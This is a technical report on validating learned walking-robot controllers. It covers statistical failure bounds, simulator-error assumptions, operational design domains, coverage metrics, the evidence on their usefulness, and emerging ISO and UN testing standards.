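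Real trials aimed at the conditions a simulator flags as risky can also put an upper bound on the robot's failure probability. Suppose the simulator flags 1% of operating conditions because the simulated robot fell there or passed only narrowly. If the real robot then passes all 300 trials run in flagged conditions, its failure probability there is below about 1%, and those conditions add at most 1% of 1%, or 1 in 10,000, to its overall failure probability. Ordinary sampling would need about 30,000 trials to put 300 of them in the flagged conditions.

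But the robot can also fail in the other 99% of conditions. The failures that simulation misses occur in conditions the simulated robot passes, and most of these will be outside the flagged set. If the developer runs another 300 trials there without a failure, the bound on the overall failure rate is still about 1%. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000 without another 30,000 trials, the developer must argue that the simulator flags nearly everything that could go wrong. That is plausible for a heavier payload, which gradually reduces the simulated safety margin, but much less plausible for a film of coolant that the simulator does not contain.

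Aiming trials at particular conditions also makes them less informative about ordinary use. If 25 of 50 real trials go to conditions that make up 1% of use, an estimate of average performance rests almost entirely on the other 25. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to score the risk of failure, uses it to choose the conditions for collecting training data, and applies weights to correct approximately for the selection. The paper notes that concentrating the selection on a few conditions can produce large weights, and the same would happen in a test.

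Testers can also choose each trial based on earlier real results. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes this for robot arms, using up to 100 real trials that vary camera position, table height and object position. A statistical model predicts the results for untested combinations. This can map average performance across the chosen factors with few real trials, but the predictions depend on the model, and factors outside the list, such as a worn gripper, remain untested.

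### Assuming a limit on the simulator's error

The remaining option is to assume how wrong the simulator can be and defend the assumption. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, derive bounds on failure probability from simulated episodes that still hold if reality differs from the simulator by a specified amount. In the simplest case, the developer assumes that the real failure probability exceeds the simulated one by no more than δ, so that

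p_real ≤ p_sim + δ.

This looks like the inequality for paired trials, with δ in place of m. But 300 clean paired trials cannot bring m below 1%, whereas the developer can set δ, the assumed gap, to any value. With δ at 1 in 20,000, about 60,000 failure-free simulated episodes support a claim of 1 in 10,000, and the calculation uses no real trials. Chen and Weng point out that such bounds are valid only if the assumed gap is correct, and that a cautious gap directly widens the bound.

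An assumption about physical quantities is easier to defend than one about probabilities, because engineers can measure friction, motor torque and delay. If the real robot's smallest safety margin in an episode never differs from the simulated margin by more than e, the real robot is safe in every condition where the simulated margin is above e. This reasoning can fail if engineers choose too small a value for e. In the drone flights by Coursey and colleagues, an engineer who added 2 metres to the largest simulated deviation on the long route would have approved a corridor of 4.5 metres on either side, and the real drone would have left it.

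*Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) measures how far the real robot departs from the simulator, then adds disturbances of that size to the simulator and tests the controller there. Controllers that passed also worked in all the hardware demonstrations, on a four-legged robot and on the small wheeled robots of the Robotarium, a shared laboratory. The method improves on testing in the plain simulator because the disturbances reflect observed errors. However, a handful of successful demonstrations cannot confirm a low failure rate, and the measured gap covers only the conditions under which the robot was measured.

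Measuring the error at every time step gives more data than recording one result per episode, but it may not reduce the number of episodes needed. An episode of 20 seconds at 50 steps a second has 1,000 steps. To keep the chance of an excessive error below 1 in 10,000 per episode, without assuming anything about how errors cluster, the chance per step has to be below 1 in 10 million. By the 3/p rule, showing this takes 30 million steps without an excessive error, or 30,000 episodes. Engineers can use fewer only if they have reason to believe that the error changes smoothly with the robot's state, so that a measurement in one state limits the error in nearby states. Contact can break that smoothness, for example when a foot catches the edge of a stair.

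*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) bounds the simulator's error, with a stated probability, over the whole state space. Such a bound could cover a stumble that never occurred during the measurements, if the stumble's positions and speeds fall within the modelled range. It would not cover changes that the state doesn't describe, such as a new floor coating or two years of gearbox wear, unless the engineers had included them when they measured the error.

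## Describing operating conditions and measuring how much of them was tested

Testers can test for a new floor coating or a worn gearbox only if someone has listed it as a condition. An operational design domain usually starts as prose, such as "indoor industrial sites with stairs, wet or dry". To draw test cases from it, testers have to list the factors it describes, divide each into levels and estimate how often each level occurs.

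### From a written domain to a list of factors

Road vehicles have the most developed scheme for describing operating conditions. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes how the international standard ISO 34503 sorts them into scenery elements, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. For an inspection robot, stairs and floor surfaces would be scenery, light and rain would be environmental conditions, and people and forklifts would be dynamic elements. The maker would have to add factors in the robot itself, such as payload, battery charge, joint wear and sensor error.

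The standard also distinguishes the conditions in which a vehicle can operate from its "target operational domain", the conditions in which it will operate. For example, a robot rated for 20-centimetre steps may work at a site without stairs. The failure rate in use depends on the target operational domain.

*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) represents a domain as a set of tuples, each giving one value for every factor. Part of the set for an inspection robot might look like this, with invented frequencies.

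| Factor | Levels | Share of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Step height | no steps / up to 15 cm / 15 to 20 cm | 60% / 25% / 15% |
| Floor surface | concrete / painted steel / steel grating | 70% / 20% / 10% |
| Floor condition | dry / wet | 95% / 5% |
| Payload | none / up to 5 kg / 5 to 10 kg | 50% / 40% / 10% |

The frequencies of single factors do not determine how often they occur together. If wetness and floor surface were independent, wet gratings would make up 10% × 5% = 0.5% of episodes. If the gratings are outdoors and all the wet episodes happen there, the share could be as high as 5%, ten times as much.

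Nobody can estimate the frequency of every combination of conditions separately, because 12 factors with 5 levels each produce 5¹², or about 244 million, combinations. If the factors were independent, 48 numbers would be enough, four for each factor. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, proposes a method between these extremes and applies it to automatic trains. Engineers specify how often each level of a factor occurs, then write a formula for each dependency, such as the effect of season on weather. An algorithm combines these into a single distribution, and a program can draw test cases from it. The distribution is less accurate if the engineers miss a dependency.

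They also have to decide how finely to divide each factor. Wiesbrock's rule is to keep dividing until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each class, though he concedes that this is hardly possible to do systematically with realistic resources. A class of steps 15 to 20 centimetres high breaks the rule if the robot starts to trip at 19. A site survey that recorded only the class would not show whether a building's steps were 16 centimetres high or 19.5.

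The frequencies of operating conditions come from site surveys and operating logs, which contain the least data on rare conditions. If wet gratings appear in 50 of 10,000 logged episodes, sampling error alone makes their estimated frequency uncertain by about 28%. Their estimated contribution to the failure probability is then at least as uncertain.

### Sequences, wear and factors nobody listed

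A list of factors usually leaves out the order of events. It would describe a robot that crosses a puddle and then climbs a painted staircase in the same way as one that climbs first, even though only the first robot gets the steps wet. Six events can happen in 720 orders, and their timing adds many more possibilities. The pushes that toppled ANYmal, for example, did so only when they were in time with its stride. Kuhn, Kacker and Raunak, from the American standards institute NIST, argue in a presentation to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that measures of test adequacy have to account for both combinations and sequences of inputs.

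Wear changes how often operating conditions occur over a robot's life. No robot in a new fleet has a gearbox with two years of use, but two years later most of them may. A single frequency for "worn gearbox" therefore describes the fleet at only one age.

Factors that nobody listed are the most serious gap, because leaving them out does not lower any coverage figure. If the list has no entry for coolant on the floor, a test campaign can cover 100% of the list without ever testing the robot on a floor with coolant on it. Testers get no hint of the missing factor from a simulator, but they may get one from a real robot if it falls repeatedly one day and never the next under conditions the list treats as identical.

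### Moving the robot to another site

Suppose a robot fails in 10% of episodes on wet gratings and never anywhere else. If wet gratings make up 0.5% of episodes, its failure probability is

0.005 × 0.10 = 0.0005,

or 0.05%, which meets a target of 1 failure in 1,000. At a site where wet gratings make up 20% of episodes, the same policy fails in 2% of episodes, forty times as often. A test of 3,000 episodes with the original mix would include only about 15 on wet gratings, and it has a 22% chance of recording no failures at all.

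Wiesbrock uses the example of a program that tells cats from dogs to show how the mix of test cases alone can change a result. The program recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and another with the proportions reversed measures 86%. At Germany's ratio of about four cats to three dogs, the accuracy would be 90.7%. Either tester could have calculated that figure by reweighting their results, because both had tested cats and dogs.

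There is a general limit on how much a change of site can do. Let P(c) be the share of episodes with condition c in the test, P′(c) the share at the new site, and f(c) the failure probability under that condition. If no condition becomes more than w times as frequent, then

p′ = Σ P′(c) · f(c) ≤ w · Σ P(c) · f(c) = w · p.

The failure probability therefore rises by a factor of at most w. The robot on wet gratings reaches this limit, with w = 40, because all its failures occur in the condition whose share grew the most. A robot with failures spread over many conditions would stay well below this limit.

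The limit applies only if c describes a full combination of factors. Suppose the test treated wetness and floor surface as independent, so that wet gratings made up 0.5% of episodes. At the new site, 10% of floors are still gratings and 5% are still wet, but all the wet ones are gratings. A maker who compared the site with the test one factor at a time would find no difference, yet wet gratings are ten times as common and the failure probability rises from 0.05% to 0.5%.

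The failure probability within each condition, f(c), also has to stay the same. If "wet" meant water in the test and means oil at the new site, f(c) changes and the limit no longer holds. If a condition occurs at the new site but never occurred in the test, w is infinite and the old results put no limit on the new failure rate.

Relying on the bound takes many more test episodes when w is large. After 2,995 failure-free episodes, a maker can claim at most 1 failure in 1,000 for the tested mix, but with w = 40 the claim for the new site weakens to at most 1 in 25. To support 1 in 1,000 there, the old test would have needed about 120,000 failure-free episodes, while a new test with the new site's mix would need only 2,995. Retesting is therefore usually the better choice in a simulator. The bound is more useful for physical trials, which cost too much to repeat for every customer, and for small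 changes in the mix.

Makers who cannot predict the mix of conditions at their customers' sites can instead set an upper bound on the failure probability in each condition separately. If the probability is at most 1 in 1,000 in each of the 20 listed conditions, it is also at most 1 in 1,000 for any mix of them. Supporting these separate claims requires at least 60,000 failure-free episodes in total.

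### Counting levels, cells and combinations

Range coverage is the simplest measure of how much of a domain the tests covered. It is the fraction of listed levels that the tests visited. *WM-Cov* (2026), a proposal for testing driving software in learned simulators, calculates it for each dimension of a test, such as the type of interaction or the level of risk.

Full range coverage can be achieved with very few runs. With 12 factors at 5 levels each, five runs can cover all 60 levels if the first run sets every factor to its first level, the second sets every factor to its second, and so on. Range coverage is then 100%, even though only 5 of about 244 million combinations have been tested.

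*WM-Cov* adds coverage of pairs of dimensions because driving failures often come from an interaction between context and behaviour. It combines all its coverage measures into one weighted score, which can hide a gap. For example, if six dimensions have equal weight, a campaign that covers five completely and half of the sixth gets 92% on the single-dimension part of the score, even if the untested half contains every high-risk case.

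Grid coverage counts full combinations of factor levels, or cells. Visiting each of the 244 million cells once, in 20-second episodes on 4,096 simulated robots running at real-time speed, would take two weeks. With ten levels per factor instead of five, it would take about 155 years. A coverage percentage also means little without the bin size, because it depends on how finely the tester divides the factors. In *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025), the search program with the widest coverage of a learned driving policy reached 8.0% of the cells with five bins per dimension and 3.4% with ten.

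Combination coverage, also called t-way coverage, is a compromise. It requires the tests to include every combination of levels for any t factors, while the other factors can take any value. For m factors with S levels each, the number of combinations is

C(m, t) · Sᵗ,

where C(m, t) is the number of ways to choose t factors from m. *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement* (2021) gives this as an upper limit on the number of tests. Far fewer are usually enough, because a single run with 12 factors visits 66 pairs and 220 triples at once. The table gives the numbers for 12 factors at 5 levels. The last column is the number of runs with randomly chosen levels, all equally likely, after which less than one combination remains unvisited on average.

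| Coverage of | Combinations | Fewest possible runs | Random runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single levels | 60 | 5 | about 20 |
| Pairs | 1,650 | at least 25 | about 180 |
| Triples | 27,500 | at least 125 | about 1,300 |
| Sets of four | 309,375 | at least 625 | about 7,900 |
| All 12 factors | 244 million | 244 million | about 4.7 billion |

A laboratory could cover all the pairs on a real robot in a few days. Random runs from the nominal distribution would take much longer, because three independent levels that each occur in 5% of episodes occur together on average once in 8,000 episodes.

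The main argument for this measure comes from ordinary software. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which testing combinations of two to four factors could find more than 90% of software failures. It also warns that such tests can miss faults that depend on more factors, and recommends adding random tests. The 90% figure may not apply to learned controllers. An ordinary program often contains an explicit rule that fails whenever two particular inputs occur together, while a walking policy may fail only sometimes under the same listed conditions.

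One run per combination is unlikely to reveal that kind of failure. If a robot fails 1% of the time on wet gratings with a heavy payload, a single run under those conditions has a 99% chance of missing the failure. Testers need 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Covering every triple 299 times takes at least 37,000 runs, which is easy in simulation but impractical for most physical test programmes.

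Simply counting the failures in tests chosen for combination coverage also gives the wrong failure rate because, as Wiesbrock objects, these tests include rare levels about as often as common ones. Half of the runs might take place on wet floors at a site where 5% of floors are wet. To estimate the failure rate in use, testers need a separate sample or importance-sampling weights.

Combination coverage can also help when the site changes. NIST (2021) describes research tools that measure the coverage of a set of inputs and the difference in coverage between two sets. A robot maker could compare the combinations recorded at a customer's site with those in the test campaign and list the untested ones, which are the combinations that make w infinite.

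### Scenarios and situations

Scenario coverage is the number of scenarios in a catalogue that the tests have run. One scenario might be a person stepping out in front of a robot that is carrying a load downstairs. Unlike a list of factors, a scenario can include the order of events. The catalogue omits any scenario that nobody wrote down. Each scenario can also vary in speed, distance and timing, and the tests will never include most of these variations.

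Situation coverage counts the external circumstances a robot has met, including terrain, obstacles, people and other robots, whether or not they were scripted. *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) compares this measure with scenario coverage in simulation and reports that scenario coverage added no information beyond situation coverage.

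The same study shows that a better test can have lower situation coverage. When the simulation had only a few other road users, giving them more ability to make decisions reduced coverage, because they produced interesting events sooner and each test stopped when one occurred. A robot test that ends at the first fall would have the same problem, since a policy that falls early visits few situations.

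### States of the robot and its network

Other measures count what happens during the test instead of the conditions around it. State coverage divides the robot's joint angles, speeds and other quantities into bins and counts how many of the resulting cells the robot has entered. *Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kusari, 2020) points out that random simulation may leave gaps in a high-dimensional state space, although developers often assume that it covers the whole space.

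State coverage is hard to interpret as a percentage of all cells. The learned simulator for ANYmal describes the robot with 45 numbers, and five bins for each would give about 3 × 10³¹ cells, so the percentage tested would always be close to zero. Many of the cells are also physically impossible, such as those with a foot below the floor, and nobody knows how many. State coverage is more useful for comparing two test campaigns, or for noticing that the robot is in a state unlike any it has been in before.

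Coverage measures based on the network itself began as a substitute for code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests have run. Code coverage gives almost no information about a neural network, because the network runs the same lines for every input. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed neuron coverage, the share of a network's artificial neurons whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test. Testers who have access to the network can calculate it with little computation.

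Neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that a test set activates, has no clear link to how thorough the test is. In *DeepXplore*, the 10,000 standard test images of handwritten digits activated 57.7% of the neurons in one network and 83.6% in another. The standard tests for another dataset reached 100%. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) reports that testers can easily achieve full neuron coverage of a network that still fails on trivial adversarial examples, inputs with small changes designed to cause errors. The measure treats each neuron separately, but a network's errors depend on how thousands of them act together.

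### The chance of meeting a new type of failure

None of these measures gives a probability. The Good–Turing estimator does, and it needs no list of factors. According to *STADS* (2018), which applies it to software testing, Alan Turing developed it while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, and ecologists use it to estimate how many species they have yet to find. Testers sort their failures into types and count the types that occurred exactly once. If there are s of these in n runs, the chance that the next run produces a type of failure not yet seen is about

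s / n.

To see why, imagine putting the n runs in random order and checking whether the last one produced a new failure type. It did if no other run had that type, which is true of exactly s runs.

Suppose 10,000 runs drawn from the nominal distribution contain 12 types of failure that occurred once each. The estimated chance that the next run produces a new type is 12/10,000, or 0.12%, so testers can expect to wait about 830 runs for one. A robot that runs 100 episodes a day would encounter a new type of failure about every eight days.

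Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, recommend s/n for deciding when to release software. The upper bound they describe holds only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 user reports, s/n averaged 29.3% and the true chance of meeting an unseen defect averaged 27.7%, but s/n was at least as high as the true chance in only 53% of samples. A developer who runs a single campaign could therefore easily get an estimate that is too low.

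Testers who want a 95% upper limit on how often episodes end in an unlisted type of failure can stop adding to the list of known types and run a fresh set of episodes. Each new episode either ends in an unlisted type of failure or does not, so the ordinary statistics for counting failures apply. If 12 of 10,000 fresh episodes end in unlisted types of failure, the upper limit is about 0.19%.

The estimate also depends on how testers define a type. If they treat every fall as its own type, s/n equals the overall failure rate. If they put all falls into one type and see at least two, s and the estimated risk of a new type are both zero. *Curiosity-Driven Testing* counted each grid cell that contained crashes as one type. With five bins per dimension, the search program found 10 types of crash for a driving policy. The same program found about 30 types with ten bins and 89 with a hundred. A robot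 maker who groups falls by cause has to make similar choices, and should make them before seeing the results.

A campaign without any failures has no failure types that occurred exactly once, so the formula gives a risk of zero, while the 3/p rule still allows 3 failures in 10,000 runs. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes a way to estimate the risk in this case. Testers sort every run by a broader feature of its behaviour, chosen so that any failure would also count as a new type. The chance of discovering a new type is then an estimated upper limit on the chance of a failure. For a walking robot, the types might be different ways of stumbling and recovering. The limit will usually be loose, because most new kinds of stumble are harmless.

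The runs also have to come from normal use. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas contrast their approach with programs that generate test inputs automatically, where the frequency of a defect reflects how the program searches rather than how people use the software. Failures that an adversary finds therefore cannot go into the formula. For a new site, the w-fold limit applies here too, so with w = 40, a 0.12% chance of meeting a new type of failure could rise to 4.8%.

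### Whether higher coverage finds more failures

Coverage would be more useful if it predicted how many failures a test campaign finds. For learned controllers, the evidence is mostly discouraging.

The clearest evidence on whether coverage helps find failures comes from running a search program with and without it. MDPFuzz, published in 2022, changes the starting conditions of earlier tests and keeps a new test for further changes if the policy scored worse or behaved in a way that was rare in earlier tests. The second criterion is a form of state coverage, and MDPFuzz's developers reported that using it found more failures. In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024) found errors in the original code, rewrote the program and compared it with a version that had no coverage criterion, running 5,000 tests with each.

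The version without coverage found at least as many failures as the version with it on all seven tasks. It found 175% more for an aircraft collision-avoidance system and 33% more for a driving policy. Calculating coverage also more than doubled the total running time on every task except driving. Mazouni and Gotlieb then tried 20 combinations of the main settings and found none that would justify the coverage criterion.

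In their comparison of search methods, Kang and colleagues attribute the weak results of the program SeqDivFuzz to its reliance on state coverage. On the two-legged walker, it found 97 crashes in the time random sampling took to find 8,026. Most of this difference comes from speed, since SeqDivFuzz completed only 7,413 tests and random sampling completed 444,764. 1.3% of SeqDivFuzz's tests ended in a crash, compared with 1.8% for random sampling. In the driving simulator, where the two ran similar numbers of tests, SeqDivFuzz found about half as many crashes as random sampling.

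It found far fewer crashes on the walker than random sampling did, but they started from more varied conditions, forming an average of 8 groups by starting condition, compared with 2 for random sampling. Grouped by how the robot moved, however, they formed only 2 groups, compared with about 16 for random sampling, so covering more conditions did not reveal more ways of falling. The different search methods also rarely found crashes from the same starting points, so a developer learns more from running several methods than from raising the coverage of one.

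*Curiosity-Driven Testing* gives the best evidence in favour of coverage. Its search program, CureFuzz, had the widest or joint widest state coverage for all five policies tested and found the most crashes for four of them. The exception was a game in which three simulated agents have to avoid one another, where another program covered about a third as many cells but found more than twice as many crashes because it mostly tested the edges of the playing area, where collisions were common.

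The other results in the same study weaken the case. Of the two rival programs, the one with wider coverage at five bins per dimension found fewer crashes for four of the five policies. CureFuzz also favours tests in which the policy scores badly, so its success may have little to do with coverage. The study did not include random sampling, which found eight times as many crashes as CureFuzz when Kang and colleagues compared them on the walker.

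*FairTest* (2026) looks for cases in which a group of learned agents shares rewards unfairly. In three of six set-ups, a rival program covered more cells but found far fewer of these cases. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026), by contrast, the method that found the most diverse failures needed at most half as many tests as random sampling to find a failure, although its advantage was not statistically significant for a simulated humanoid, the subject closest to a real robot. Spreading tests out may therefore help to find a first failure quickly, even if it does not maximise the number found.

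Researchers have examined coverage of external conditions less thoroughly. Hawkins and Alexander (2019), in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, planted faults in simple driving software and found that situation coverage detected them only very slightly better than random tests. They expect a larger benefit for more complex and mature software but did not test this. *ComOpT* (2021) describes combination tests that found many failures in Baidu's Apollo driving software, including collisions with pedestrians and an inability to make simple right turns.

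*Feature-Interaction Sampling for Scenario-based Testing of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, a study in a list of publications kept by NIST, reports a more favourable result. Choosing tests by combination coverage greatly reduced the number needed, and the tests still caught about the same share of planted faults. Results from planted faults may not apply to learned controllers, however, because engineers insert such faults at known points in a program, while a policy's weaknesses come from training.

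Neuron coverage has performed worst. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) re-examined earlier work and reports that methods that seek high coverage uncover fewer defects than those that use the network's gradients to search directly for errors. For reinforcement-learned policies, *Bridging the Gap Between Models in RL* cites recent studies in which raising neuron coverage did not necessarily help and might even be harmful.

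These studies count failures found in simulated tests, mostly for small tasks with policies that fail about once in 100 episodes. They do not measure whether robots with higher test coverage fail less often in use. A developer who reports 95% coverage therefore has little evidence that the robot is safer than one with 80% coverage. Low coverage is easier to interpret. If no test put the robot on a wet grating with a heavy payload, its failure probability in those conditions could be anything, however many episodes it passed in others.

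## What safety standards require of testing and what a coverage standard would need

International rules for road vehicles now call for makers to provide evidence of test coverage. Robots with learned controllers have no clear equivalent. The closest robot standards are either unfinished or cover mainly protective functions, such as stops and speed limits.

### What the robot standards cover

The most relevant document is ISO/CD 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, a draft from the International Organization for Standardization. It covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power", including two-legged, four-legged and wheeled balancing robots. A committee is still reviewing the draft, so its requirements may change. The public abstract covers all significant hazards in intended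 use and foreseeable misuse, but contains nothing about learned controllers, test coverage or simulator accuracy. It is too short to rule out such requirements in the full text.

The draft applies only to workplaces that bar or restrict public access. It also leaves out the hazards of extreme climates, underground use and nuclear environments. Spot works in arctic mines and in nuclear plants being decommissioned, so even a finished standard would cover only some of the hazards at those sites.

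ISO is also revising ISO 13482, its 2014 standard for service robots outside industry and medicine. According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, the new edition has reached the final draft stage. The draft sets safety requirements based on the conditions of physical contact between robots and people, and adds information on functional safety, which concerns the reliability of protective functions. Its abstract does not mention coverage or simulation either.

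ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard revised in 2025, deals mainly with robot arms and the work cells around them. It relies on protective functions and specifies how reliable they must be. It sets no coverage target for learned policies and no accuracy test for simulators. This makes sense for an arm behind a fence, because the fence protects people whatever the arm does, but a walking robot that shares a corridor with workers has no such barrier.

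The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, sets broad safety goals but no coverage figure. It requires an independent body to assess machines in which a machine-learning system with "self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function. Whether this rule applies to a walking policy is debatable, because the policy's weights normally stay fixed after release and a maker might argue that walking is not a safety function. The counterargument is that a balancing robot becomes dangerous as soon as its balance control fails.

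In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, Prather and Keller (2025) report the findings of a study group at the engineering association IEEE. They point out that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable when it stands still. They call stability the "critical bottleneck" for humanoids and the area where performance metrics and safety validation are most urgently needed. The report imposes no requirements, but it suggests that the standards body ASTM should lead on test methods, IEEE on metrics and ISO on safety thresholds. A coverage standard would need all three, so the work could easily stall between the three organisations.

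### The UN rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted rules for self-driving vehicles. It held two votes because its members belong to two different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26, published as document ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/139, falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes a Global Technical Regulation as a non-binding template that each country decides whether to adopt.

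Both sets of rules require a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. The maker must show that the vehicle is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. A robot standard could not easily use this benchmark, because nobody has comparable figures for how often people fall on colleagues during inspections.

Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes a paragraph of the UN regulation that requires makers to explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage", where ODD is the operational design domain. Assessors then check whether simulation, track tests and road tests together cover enough to support the safety case. Makers can measure coverage in the scenarios they test and in the driving skills the vehicle demonstrates.

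Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, describes reasonable coverage as a pass/fail criterion. An assessor can reject a safety case with too little coverage, but the quoted paragraphs contain no passing threshold. The maker proposes both the measure and the target, so two makers could both report 95% coverage after testing very different amounts. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explained in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

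The requirements for simulators follow the same approach. Makers must show that their virtual tests meet credibility criteria. London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* reports that the draft, before the vote, asked makers to document the limitations, assumptions and sources of uncertainty of their simulation software, estimate its numerical errors and explain any differences between simulated and real results. The draft set no minimum accuracy and required only that the quality of a simulation be proportionate to the risk. London, who works for a simulator company, suggests that the drafters avoided a threshold because accuracy depends heavily on how engineers configure a simulation.

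A robot maker that followed these rules would have to disclose that its simulator does not model oil on the floor. This would improve on much current practice. But the maker could disclose and explain the omission and still have no evidence about how often the robot falls on oil.

After approval, the manufacturer has to monitor its vehicles and report significant safety events. This monitoring can reveal conditions that nobody listed, but only after vehicles have encountered them on the road.

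Regulation No. 185 will take effect around 30 January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's 62 members, meaning at least 13, object. The official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026, gives them six months to do so. The Korea Herald quotes the secretary of the responsible UN working party, who also expects the rules to take effect in January 2027. Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a repost of a UN News story from the day of the vote, instead gives "roughly one month". That figure may come from confusion with the time between the vote and the notice, which was also about a month. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 has no single starting date for drivers or makers, since each country has to write it into its own law.

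The rules do not settle how to assess learned behaviour. In October 2026, Japan proposed a review of how they apply to end-to-end systems, in which one AI model handles everything from perception to decisions. GlobalAutoRegs summarises Japan's concerns as limited insight into the model's decisions, poor reproducibility and the difficulty of finding the cause of an accident. All three concerns also apply to a learned walking policy. Britain also listed requirements in the UN regulation that have no matching assessment provisions, so there may be no defined way to check whether manufacturers meet them.

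Two older standards use similar methods. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and leaves the maker to justify its own test targets. ISO 34502 sets out a scenario-based method for evaluating automated driving, with emphasis on critical situations that a careful driver could foresee and prevent. Robot makers could borrow the structure of either, but they would still have to decide how many examples of a condition, such as a wet staircase, to test.

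### A coverage standard for an inspection robot

A coverage standard would have to make it possible to compare test results between manufacturers and to see gaps in testing. The table shows what it might specify for a four-legged inspection robot on an industrial site with stairs, steel gratings and workers. The figures are illustrative.

| Element | Entry for the inspection robot |
|---|---|
| Conditions and frequencies | 12 factors with up to five levels each, and their joint frequencies from a year of site logs; valid at sites where no combination is more than twice as common |
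| Failures | A fall, a collision with a person, a leg striking a stair or an unplanned shutdown, within a 20-second episode |
| Combination depth | Every combination of three factors at least 299 times in simulation; any three of six listed events in every order |
| Failure search | Pushes, orientation errors and steering commands varied together within stated limits; 14 independent searches of a declared length |
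| Paired trials | 300 drawn from the site's normal mix of conditions, and 100 close to the simulated limits for friction, payload and step height |
| Bound | A 95% upper limit on the failure probability, with and without assumptions about the simulator |
| Retesting | All simulated tests after any change to the network, with a count of earlier attempts, plus new paired trials |

The maker has to record where the frequency of each condition came from, because readers of a table can't otherwise tell a guess from a figure based on a year of logs. Allowing for differences between sites makes the test longer. If a combination of conditions can be twice as common at some sites as in the tested mix, the maker has to show at most 1 failure in 2,000 episodes for the tested mix to claim at most 1 in 1,000 at those sites. That takes 5,990 failure-free episodes instead of 2,995.

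The standard also needs a procedure for adding conditions to the list. If a robot falls in service and engineers trace the fall to coolant, coolant is added and the maker repeats the affected tests. Without this procedure, the maker could keep reporting full coverage of a list it knows is incomplete.

A coverage standard needs a separate limit for each type of failure. If it limited only the total number of failures, a maker could offset additional falls by reducing harmless knocks against stairs. An unplanned shutdown should count as a failure even when the electronics worked as intended, because a robot that shuts down halfway up a staircase may fall to the bottom.

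With 12 factors at five levels, about 47,000 random runs are enough to test every combination of three factors at least 299 times, if all levels are equally likely. These runs would take roughly 260 hours of simulated walking, which 4,096 copies running at real-time speed would finish in about four minutes. A laboratory that manages 100 physical trials a day would need about 470 days. People writing a standard can therefore require extensive testing of combinations in simulation, but have to choose physical tests much more carefully.

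The order of events needs a separate requirement. Suppose the six events are crossing a puddle, climbing stairs, picking up a load, reversing, receiving a push and meeting a worker. There are 20 ways to choose three of them, and each set of three can occur in six orders, which makes 120 sequences. One run with all six events contains 20 of these, so covering all 120 takes at least six runs, and the actual number will be somewhat higher.

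A maker who reports that an adversary found no failures has to state how hard the adversary searched. The number of searches matters as well as their length, because each search can settle on a different way of attacking the policy. If a single search has a 20% chance of finding a particular weakness, 14 independent searches reduce the chance of missing it to about 4%.

Nobody knows the 20% figure in advance, but an assessor can estimate it by planting a weakness. For example, the assessor could train a version of the policy without sideways pushes and count how many searches find that it falls when pushed from the side. A search method that usually misses this weakness would provide poor evidence that the real policy is safe.

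Using two teams gives another check. Suppose one finds 12 types of failure and the other finds 10, with six types in common. If the searches are independent and all types are equally easy to find, the estimated total is

12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

Together the teams have found 16 failures, so about four remain. The estimate will be too low if some failures are much easier to find than others, because both teams will find the easy ones and the large overlap will make the search look nearly complete.

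Paired trials near the failure boundary, run in simulation and on the real robot, show whether the simulator puts the boundary in the right place. Suppose the simulated robot starts to slip when the friction coefficient drops below 0.30, but the real robot starts to slip at 0.38. If the slipperiest floor on site has a coefficient of 0.35, the robot passes every simulated test but slips at work. The standard has to specify the response to such a mismatch. The maker could correct the simulator and repeat the tests, or exclude floors with a coefficient below 0.38 plus a safety margin.

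Boundary trials cannot replace the 300 trials from the normal mix, since a hazard missing from the simulator has no simulated boundary.

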